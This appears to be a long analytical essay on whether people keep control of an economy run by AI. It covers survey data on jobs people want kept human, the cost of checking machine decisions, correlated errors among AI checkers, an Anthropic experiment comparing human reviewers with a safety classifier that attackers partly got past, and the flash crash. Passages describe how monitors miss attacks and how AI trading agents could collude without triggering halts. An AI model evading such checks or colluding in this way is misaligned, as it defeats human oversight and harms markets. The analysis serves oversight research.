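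This is good evidence that people buy different things as they get richer, but weaker evidence that they buy more human company. The services counted here include insurance and telecommunications as well as haircuts, and AI may take over much of that work. Household spending is more relevant. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and Imas reports that the gap was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

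### One print or five hundred

Some of the demand for human work may be hard to satisfy because it involves comparison with other people. Imas draws on the French thinker René Girard's idea of mimetic desire, which holds that people want things partly because others want them. In an experiment with Kristof Madarasz, Imas found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that the experimenters would exclude some participants at random from getting it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't paying more to show off.

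Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested what happens to this effect when AI makes the product. Participants bid real money for physical art prints. Each participant saw only one description, which said whether a person or AI had made the print and whether it was the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-made one. Imas thinks this is because people regard anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies are said to exist. He told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21 per cent in his essay.

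The experiment measures how much people value exclusivity. A collector may want a print more because nobody else can have it, but patients don't usually value a nurse for that reason. Most jobs in the relational sector are in fields such as care and teaching, where the human's value would have to come from warmth, attention or trust. Imas thinks people also want those things for their own sake, but the experiment is poor evidence of that.

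### Singers in medieval Mongolia

The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), agrees that even a mild taste for human services could in principle come to dominate the economy. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods a person has and L the quantity of human services. In one version of his model, the person's satisfaction is

N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

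N is the most satisfaction a person can get from the existing kinds of machine-made goods, however many they have. Human services can add at most 1. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to the buyer. The second column of the table shows what happens if N stays at 10.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Share spent on human services if N stays at 10 | Share spent on human services if N grows in step with K |
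|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

If the range of goods is fixed, people end up with so many of them that one more is worth almost nothing, and they spend nearly all their money on services from other people. But N rises whenever somebody invents a kind of good that no quantity of the old ones could replace. If inventions keep pace with production, as in the last column, human services become a tiny share of spending even though people like them as much as before.

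Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 arguing that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend almost all their income on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their income on singers, largely because inventors came up with cars and smartphones. In his smaller example, Coca-Cola could limit the supply of its original drink, but the drink's share of American soda sales still fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent because other firms kept inventing new sodas.

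Human services also take up the customer's time, which is limited. Someone may skip a play they would enjoy, even a free one, because they have something better to do that evening. Trammell expects machines to keep improving the alternatives. People may also compete for other scarce things, such as natural beaches or victory in lawsuits and wars, and spend money on them that might have gone to singers.

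Imas answers that performers are the wrong group to count because they are a tiny part of the economy, unlike workers in care, education and hospitality. He also argues that craftsmen declined because a machine-made shirt did the job of a handmade one at a tiny fraction of the price, and most households were too poor to turn it down. Once everybody can afford the basics, he argues, spending can shift back towards things in which the maker matters. He points to billionaires, who already buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on such things since the Dark Ages, and that we can learn little from this about what people will buy when they are richer still and have goods that don't exist yet. Using billionaires to predict the spending of a future middle class is like using a rich man in medieval England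 to predict the budget of an American who earns $40,000 today.

Today's billionaires make a better comparison than medieval lords, because they can already choose from an enormous range of mass-produced substitutes. But Trammell seems to have the better argument about the very long run, since Imas's formal model leaves out new kinds of goods. Both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive products, but that labour's share of income fell anyway because technology kept creating new uses for capital. Over the next few decades, human services could still absorb many of the workers who lose other jobs. In Patel's interview, Trammell called a negligible share for singers his central prediction but said it could go either way, while Imas complained that nobody has the data. Settling the question would require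 measuring, for each job and task, how much more people will pay to have a human do it.

### What people say should stay human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School used a more direct method in *Performance or Principle* (2025). They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first with today's AI in mind and then with an imagined AI that does the job better and more cheaply than humans.

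The public supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with existing AI, and 58 per cent when Friis and Riley told them to assume that the AI was better and cheaper. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance. About 12 per cent of occupations stayed off-limits because people found it morally repugnant to automate them. People were reluctant to automate the remaining 30 per cent or so, but didn't find it repugnant. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives bakers and nuclear reactor operators as examples of jobs for which technical advances alone weren't enough.

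Friis and Riley measured repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the highest and lowest scores:

| Occupation | Repugnance of using AI |
|---|---|
| Priests, ministers and other clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare staff | 5.86 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in administrative law | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Transport planners | 2.38 |
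| File clerks | 2.17 |

The survey produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. That is enough to show that people rate clergy differently from file clerks, but not to rank clergy against childcare workers. Respondents weren't rating their own jobs. Riley also cautions that the answers are hypothetical and that people may feel less comfortable once automation starts.

Other research suggests that opponents of AI are much more stubborn. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes surveys of representative samples of Americans in which most opponents said they wouldn't change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Their attitudes to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions were also correlated, as if they were judging AI in general. The two findings are compatible because these opponents are a minority. An earlier version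 of the study, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, found that most participants didn't oppose the uses of AI it asked about. A committed minority can sustain a market for human work, as vegetarians sustain vegetarian restaurants, but that market will probably be fairly small.

Workers may have different views from the public. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks from their own jobs. Their database, WORKBank, combines the answers with ratings from 52 AI experts. Workers had to consider job security and enjoyment before saying how much they wanted AI to do a task. Even so, the average answer was on the favourable side of the scale for 46.1 per cent of tasks, and the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, it was favourable for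 only 17.1 per cent. One worker in that sector ruled out "content creation" but wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious.

The study also introduced a Human Agency Scale with five levels. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, at H3 human and AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI can't function without continuous human involvement. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 most often. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought the technology required, and the two groups agreed on only 26.9 per cent of tasks. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5.

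But these levels come from a question about how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers mix what workers want with what they believe AI can do, and those beliefs go out of date quickly. Shao and colleagues collected their data in the first five months of 2025, when H5 was still the experts' most common rating for mathematicians' tasks. Also, an editor who wants to keep editing can't make anyone pay for it. Workers' wishes matter most where workers can organise or own the business. Elsewhere, they mainly show where automation will meet resistance.

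### What people choose

Clergy had the highest repugnance score in Friis and Riley's survey, yet *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) points out that religious chatbots are popular. A believer may consistently want a human priest and ask a chatbot about scripture, because the survey was about replacing a person and she is adding a machine. The effect on the priest can still be similar to replacement, because people bring him fewer of their questions. He might keep his job with everybody's approval while gradually losing influence over what his congregation believes.

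What people say they want may also be a poor guide to how they use AI companions and AI advice. They can sincerely say that friendship, therapy and love should be human and still spend their evenings talking to software. Stating that preference in a survey is easy, but seeing a human therapist means paying for the hour, joining a waiting list and perhaps feeling embarrassed, while a chatbot is available immediately. People also face this choice every day, so a small advantage in convenience can add up to a large change in habits even if nobody's principles change.

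People would sometimes pay to avoid a human. Trammell observes that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and he expects nearly everyone to do so eventually. Starbucks customers seem to prefer human staff. Baristas help make a café pleasant to sit in, whereas taxi passengers mostly want to get somewhere.

Experiments with art suggest that people's preference for human work also depends on what they compare it with. In one exercise described by Columbia Business School, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. But they rated the human-made art as more creative and valuable only when they saw it beside AI art, not when AI went unmentioned. According to *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, the bias against AI persisted even when AI had only assisted a human artist.

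This gives artists a reason to hide any help they get from AI, and sellers a reason to label machine work as human. Buyers can easily tell that a barista or nurse in front of them is human, but it is much harder to tell whether a novel, an illustration or therapy by text comes from a person. The market for human work in these fields could fail even if buyers strongly prefer it, because those who can't tell the difference will stop paying for it.

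### Chess after the machines won

Chess players have had longer than almost anyone else to adjust to machines that outperform them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. The next year Kasparov played a match in Spain in which both players could consult a computer. He hoped that a human's long-term planning and a machine's calculation would together produce better chess than either alone.

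For some time, people could improve on the play of chess computers by working with them. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of humans and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs knew which program to trust in each kind of position and how to make it search deeper. Many people took this as a model for work in general, in which AI would do the calculation and humans would provide the judgement.

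But the programs kept improving, and eventually human partners had hardly anything to add. A human who overruled the machine was more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, almost every game now ends in a draw. That leaves the players very little room to show that they contribute anything. They may still be contributing, since perfect play by both sides may lead to a draw.

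Chess between unaided humans has remained popular. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Kasparov's defeat. Trammell doubts that human work will keep a large share of the economy, but he agrees that people are willing to spend more in total on watching humans play than on watching bots. Spectators don't mind that a phone can beat the world champion, because they want to know which person will win and whether she will stay calm under pressure.

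Humans still control competitive chess in the sense that they set its aims and achieve them. Federations and organisers decide the rules, the time limits and who qualifies, and players try to beat other people without help, which no machine can do for them. But humans are no longer the authority on what counts as a good move. Professionals memorise openings that computers found, and commentators check the computer's evaluation before they praise a sacrifice.

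Keeping computers out of chess games also takes work. Organisers scan players for hidden devices, and online platforms look for moves that resemble a computer's too closely. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing a game and later accused his opponent of cheating. The opponent denied cheating in that game. Suspicion alone can damage the sport, because its value depends on the moves being human.

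Chess is also unusually easy to protect. Nobody needs strong chess moves for anything else, so a tournament that bans computers loses nothing its audience wants. A hospital that banned computers from reading scans to keep radiology human would miss tumours. Chess is therefore a good model for sport, live performance and some crafts, where people want the human effort itself. It is only a partial model for teaching and nursing, where people want both the human and the result.

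### A human presence or a human decision

Demand for human work gives people a role, but it gives them control only if customers want a human to decide. If a machine makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, and Imas's doctor explains both to the patient, then the patient is paying for her kindness and the machine has the real authority. Her job may be secure and well paid, but demand for human doctors could stay high in this way while humans lost control of medicine. Patients might be slow to notice because they would still be talking to a person.

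Judges are a more promising case. Administrative law judges, who decide disputes such as claims for public benefits, are near the top of Friis and Riley's list, probably because people find it repugnant for a machine to make the ruling. That preference directly supports human control. But someone who wants a human judge can't switch to a rival court the way she could switch cafés, so her preference has no effect until lawmakers or the court act on it.

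People can also keep control of small groups and institutions that exist mainly because people value human involvement, such as a chess club, a string quartet or a village nursery. The members set the aims, and a faster rival can't make those aims pointless. This control could matter a great deal for the quality of people's lives, but it gives them little power over anything else, because most of the activity is what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which the rest of the economy can grow without.

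Even the small spheres of human work depend on customers with money. Patel points out that people who sell services to one another will also buy from the automated economy, while machines won't buy coffee from a human barista. Suppose people spend 70 per cent of their income on each other's services and 30 per cent on automated goods. Of every 100 units they start with, 70 come back to them as pay after one round of spending, 49 after two and only 17 after five. The rest goes to the machines' owners, and it returns only if those owners buy human services themselves or somebody taxes them. *Don't write off human labor yet* argues that human work will survive only if the preferences of humans, not machines, define what the market demands. In this example, it also matters which humans have the money to spend.

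Trammell expects wealth to become concentrated among people who would rather compete over how much they own than over how many others they employ, so demand for human service may be low. If he is wrong and the wealthy do want human service, most people could have work, but they would depend on a small group of customers who could take their money elsewhere. Private tutors and personal chefs, for example, would have some say over the lesson or the meal, but almost no say over how their customers use their wealth.

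## Can humans check work done faster than they can follow?

Even if neither the economy nor its customers need people to make decisions, people might keep control by checking what the machines decide. The difficulty is the volume. Suppose the bank that lends by machine makes 100,000 loan decisions a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs about 417 full-time reviewers. Two minutes is long enough to read a summary but not to call an employer or question a valuation. At half an hour per application, the bank would need 6,250 reviewers.

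### What a sample can catch

The bank could instead check a random 1 per cent of decisions, which would take just over four reviewers. If 2 per cent of the model's decisions are wrong, the reviewers should find about 20 mistakes a day, and their estimate of the error rate will usually be right to within a percentage point. If a software update doubled the error rate, they would find about 40 and know by evening that something had gone wrong. A board that sets lending policy may not need to know much more than the error rate and whether it has changed.

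Sampling does little for individual applicants, though. Of the 2,000 wrong decisions the model makes that day, about 1,980 take effect without anyone looking at them.

Rare errors also take a long time to turn up. Suppose the model wrongly refuses ten applicants a day because their employers have recently changed their names. Each day the sample has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so it takes 30 days to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a case. By then the bank has turned away 300 sound borrowers, and the reviewer who sees the first case still has to realise that it is part of a pattern. A single disastrous loan has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so a sensible bank would also review every loan above a certain size.

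These figures depend on reviewers recognising a mistake when they see one. Loan reviewers often can't, because a bad loan may look just like a good one until the borrower stops paying.

### What checking costs

This delay is central to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, in which Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate it falls as compute and recorded knowledge grow. The verification cost is what a human has to spend to find out whether the machine's output is what people wanted. In their model it equals

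w × t ÷ S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome becomes clear, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost because experts can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them.

The delay before the outcome is clear matters even if checking the work takes an hour, because whoever approves it remains responsible until then. Treating the cost of approval as strictly proportional to this delay is a simplification, since approving a 30-year mortgage does not cost 30 times as much as approving a one-year loan.

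A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the human wage. It can afford to check the result when the verification cost is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones. The examples and percentages in the table are invented.

| Zone | Machines can do it cheaply | People can afford to check it | Example | Share of tasks |
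|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Writing software that has good tests | 30% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Planning a pension fund's investments for 30 years | 40% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Unblocking a drain | 20% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Bringing up a foster child | 10% |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks machines can do minus the share people can afford to check. Here it is 70 minus 50, or 20 percentage points. That figure understates the problem, as Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge, because being able to check a drain doesn't help people check a pension plan. For 40 per cent of the tasks, machines can do the work cheaply but nobody can afford to check it. Firms will automate many of these tasks anyway, because they get the savings at once and other people bear much of the later damage.

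People can check a machine's work without understanding the machine. Biologists, for example, can test a predicted protein structure without knowing how the model arrived at it. The range of work that is safe to give AI can therefore keep growing as AI becomes harder to understand, as long as the results remain easy to test.

### Why the checkers might disappear

Catalini, Hui and Wu call human checking unstable because automation erodes the experience that checking depends on. The first cause is that firms stop training juniors, which Kulveit and colleagues also describe. Catalini, Hui and Wu's model adds a timescale by assuming that experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate. Experience therefore settles at the amount of practice per year divided by the yearly rate of fading.

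Suppose a profession gains one unit of experience a year and loses 10 per cent of its total to forgetting and retirement. Its experience settles at 10 units. If machines take over four-fifths of the practice, experience falls towards 2 units and checking eventually costs five times as much. The fall is slow, so the profession still has about 6 units after seven years, but its employers have lower wage bills from the first day.

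The paper cites evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the first half of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking. Firms could replace lost practice with simulations, as airlines do when they train pilots for engine failures. Simulations can teach people what experts in their profession already know, but probably nothing beyond that, since a machine could also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

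The second cause is the "codifier's curse", the paper's name for the way experts' recorded corrections train the machines that replace them. An expert gains nothing by refusing to supply corrections, because a competitor with similar knowledge will supply them and be paid instead.

This second argument is weaker as an argument about control. The same records that train the machine can also make checking cheaper, for example by letting a reviewer compare a new decision with thousands of old ones whose outcomes the bank already knows. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend collecting such records. The curse clearly threatens experts' pay, but it widens the measurability gap only if the records reduce the cost of automating work faster than the cost of checking it.

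### What could keep checking affordable

Legal liability makes firms willing to spend more on checking, because they have to pay when an unchecked decision goes wrong. Without it, they have reason to spend too little, because outsiders bear part of the harm and because any firm that develops better methods of checking pays the full cost while its competitors share the benefit. But liability rewards firms for preventing harm, whether or not a human does it, as in the invented market with and without human approval.

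Better tools can help reviewers spot problems sooner. A bank, for instance, might watch whether borrowers start paying their other bills late instead of waiting for them to default. But early signs are only a proxy for the outcome, and a model trained on them may learn to improve the signs without improving the outcome.

Records of origin, such as tamper-evident logs, can show which model made a decision, what data it used and who approved it, so an investigator doesn't have to reconstruct this by hand. They can't prove that the person who approved a loan read the application, or that the decision was right.

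Catalini, Hui and Wu also propose limiting how much unchecked work firms may deploy. Suppose that half of all machine work goes unchecked and a tenth of that serves the wrong aim. If society will tolerate one unit of such misdirected work, firms can deploy 20 units of machine work. If they halve the unchecked share, they can deploy 40. Under such a rule, firms would have to check a larger share of the work in order to grow. But someone would have to estimate how much of the unchecked work serves the wrong aim, which is hard to know without checking it.

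Insurance could play a similar role, since an insurer that pays for machines' mistakes has a reason to inspect the machines. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this business to become concentrated in a few firms that have enough capital and scarce experts. Those firms would then have considerable influence over what everyone else's machines may do.

### When one AI checks another

Having a second model check the first would reduce the need for human reviewers, but Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that it creates false confidence, because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. They represent this effect as a multiplier on the rate at which machines drift from human aims. They assume the multiplier is large and don't measure it.

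Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 10 per cent of loans, and a second model that checks it is also wrong about 10 per cent. A mistake gets through when both are wrong about the same loan.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Wrong decisions that pass the check | Share of mistakes the check removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |

A bank that assumed errors were independent would believe that 1 per cent of its decisions were wrong when the true figure was several times higher. The check still removes some mistakes in every row.

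*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, found the highest correlation in the table. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data hardly changed it. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Errors may also be unusually correlated in forecasting, since a surprising event misleads everyone who relied on the same news.

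More capable models may still fail to catch each other's mistakes, because they can make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models, or if they shared a developer or underlying architecture.

Using models from different developers helps somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but a shared blind spot remained. Reading internal activity instead of written answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent because the readings were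 more accurate. Their errors still overlapped at least as much as those in the written answers.

Different kinds of checker may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, using both to mark work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one judge to the other helped little. Some of these judgments may have counted as errors only because the human markers followed conventions they never wrote down, which no judge could have known.

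All of this evidence compares AI checkers with an ideal independent checker. The bank's actual alternative is a tired person with 239 other applications to read, and AI can do much better than that person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which used to ask users for permission before it acted. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command.

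The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the commands, while Anthropic's automated check, a model that classifies each action as safe or risky, blocked 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's performance stayed the same.

The human check would also have added little to the automated one. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so people's mistakes overlapped with the machine's too, probably because some commands were harder to recognise.

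Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The test involved clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier should be best at catching, so it is weak evidence about whether a classifier would catch a plausible design that fails after two years. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

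Deliberate attacks are harder to catch than the mistakes of careless agents. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and it also missed fewer of the attacks Anthropic had never seen. An attacker who could keep trying would still get through a check like this before long.

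False confidence is therefore a risk with human checkers as well as AI ones. If the bank's four reviewers caught mistakes at the testers' rate, they would notice about 3 of the 20 wrong decisions in each day's sample and might report an error rate of 0.3 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The bank could detect this by slipping known mistakes into the queue, as Anthropic did, and it could test an AI checker the same way. But the test works only for mistakes that somebody already knows how to recognise. People had to open the files themselves to discover that an automated judge had overrated GPT-5.5's freelance work.

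### How people supervise agents

Users of AI agents are already giving up step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when the default settings required users to approve each action. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

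Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but an interruption isn't always an act of oversight. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

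People supervised difficult work less closely than easy work. In software that customers built on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Overall, 73 per cent of actions seemed to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions itself, without data on what happened outside the software. An average over individual actions can also hide the few that matter most.

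By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but the experiment suggests that many people had stopped reading the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped them. In August, Anthropic also made the automated check the default for most subscribers, and in October it announced plans to do the same in most of its other Claude apps.

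But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the *plans* that Claude Code showed them before starting work. A plan comes up once per task instead of dozens of times, and it concerns what the user wants, which the user can judge better than any classifier can. These users gave up control over individual decisions but kept some control over the aim. That is a reasonable division of labour if the agent follows the plan, but a user who checks only the plan has to rely on the automated check or the finished result to find out whether it did.

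### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

In financial markets, computers already make most trades far too fast for anyone to approve them, and people control trading mainly through rules they set in advance. The best-known test of such rules is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reconstructs the events from trading records and the regulators' report. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It therefore sold faster when volume rose, even if volume was rising because prices were falling.

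High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts at first. But they and other middlemen were never willing to hold more than about 6,000 contracts between them. By 2:45:28, offers to buy totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It was set to do so whenever a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a fixed range. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price, as it does every morning. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier level.

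The pause gave buyers time to return. It didn't correct the program that had started the trouble, which kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Trading stopped automatically at 2:45:28, under rules people had set earlier when they chose the price range and the length of the pause.

Other rules failed that day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, had rules for halting the entire share market, but the first threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow fell about 9 per cent, so trading was not halted. Individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had recovered. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent different from those a few minutes earlier. One fund company told the SEC that five of its funds had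 traded at a cent or less.

After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices but let many other bad trades stand. The official report, quoted in Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*, warned that traders may be less willing to trade if they don't know which trades will be cancelled.

Regulators then changed the rules. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC's *Stock market circuit breakers* describes a later rule that blocks trades outside a band around the stock's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee judged that the five-second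 pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke.

The investigation took much longer than the halt. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full findings to 30 September, so regulators needed almost five months to explain half an hour of trading. They could do this only because the exchange had recorded every E-mini trade, with the account on each side and the time to the nearest second.

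### Where a halt would work

Trading halts worked because several conditions held at once. Price is a single number that everybody can see immediately, and a sudden collapse is a fairly reliable sign of trouble. All E-mini trades pass through one exchange, which can stop them. A pause of a few seconds does almost no harm, and exchanges can cancel some trades that shouldn't have happened. Regulators also had the authority to change the rules once they understood what had gone wrong.

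Even in finance, halts serve only one aim, preventing sudden disorder. That aim still matters as AI agents begin to trade. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that such agents could make price swings worse by reacting in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). This would be another effect of correlated errors, and a halt might contain it. The Bank is exploring "kill switches" to do this (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*). Human traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*) expect the risk of rogue agents to help keep them in work for a while.

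Collusion would be harder to stop. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) suggests that AI speculators could jointly manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. If agents kept prices only slightly worse for everyone else, prices would stay within their bands and would not trigger a halt. Regulators would have to suspect collusion and then find the pattern in the trading records.

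Slow feedback causes trouble even when a machine only has to estimate a price. Catalini, Hui and Wu give the example of Zillow, an American property company that used a pricing model to buy houses until 2021. The model systematically overvalued houses as the market changed. Zillow learned what a house was worth only when it resold it, and by then it had bought many more.

The results of lending decisions take even longer to appear. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators and too little time to react among the ways a control loop can fail. A halt gives people time to react, but it doesn't make late signals arrive sooner. If defaults start to appear two years after the bank grants its loans, the model will have made 73 million decisions by then. The bank could still use a halt for problems that show up quickly, such as a sudden drop in approvals for one region.

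In some areas, stopping work is itself harmful. A hospital can't suspend treatment while engineers inspect its software, and a benefits office that stops payments may leave people unable to pay their rent. These institutions need a fallback during a halt, usually staff who can still do the work. Many of their mistakes are also permanent, such as a wasted year of a child's schooling, whereas an exchange can cancel a trade.

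When harm is slow to appear, people can keep control by expanding the use of machines slowly enough to gather evidence first. The bank could let a new model decide 1 per cent of its loans for two years and compare the results with those of the old one. A bad model would have made 730,000 decisions before anyone knew, instead of 73 million. But a rival that skipped the trial could use its new model for every loan from the first day. Few banks would choose to wait two years, so a regulator would probably have to make them all run the trial, much as medicines regulators require trials before a company can sell a drug.

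## Does human judgment stay independent when AI advises?

Audits, trials and halts depend on people who can still judge what they see. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to leave fewer such people. She considered industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handles normal operation and a human operator watches it, ready to take over in an emergency.

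An operator who runs a plant by hand every day can move it smoothly to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments. This skill fades without use. After months of only watching, the same operator may overcorrect and make the plant swing above and below its target, and then he can't tell whether the readings show a fault or his own clumsiness. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

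Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which hardly anything happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have no better standard to judge by.

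Her operator keeps the right to take over but loses the ability to do it well, so he has formal but not real authority. A person with an AI adviser still decides every case and so gets practice every day. But that practice helps prevent the same loss of ability only if people keep forming their own opinions once they can see the AI's advice.

### Doctors who see the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation instead of one's own judgment or other evidence. It includes acting on bad advice and overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. To measure it, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the machine.

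Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, the doctor saw the answer of an AI system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, judged whether the citations supported that answer, and could then change their own. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's counts.

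| Who answers | Right answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing the AI's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Doctor or AI, whichever was right | 692 | 94.0% |

The AI helped the doctors, but they would have done better still by copying it every time, and best by knowing when to copy it. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Such cases justify having a human decide, and the doctors kept their right answer in 31 of them.

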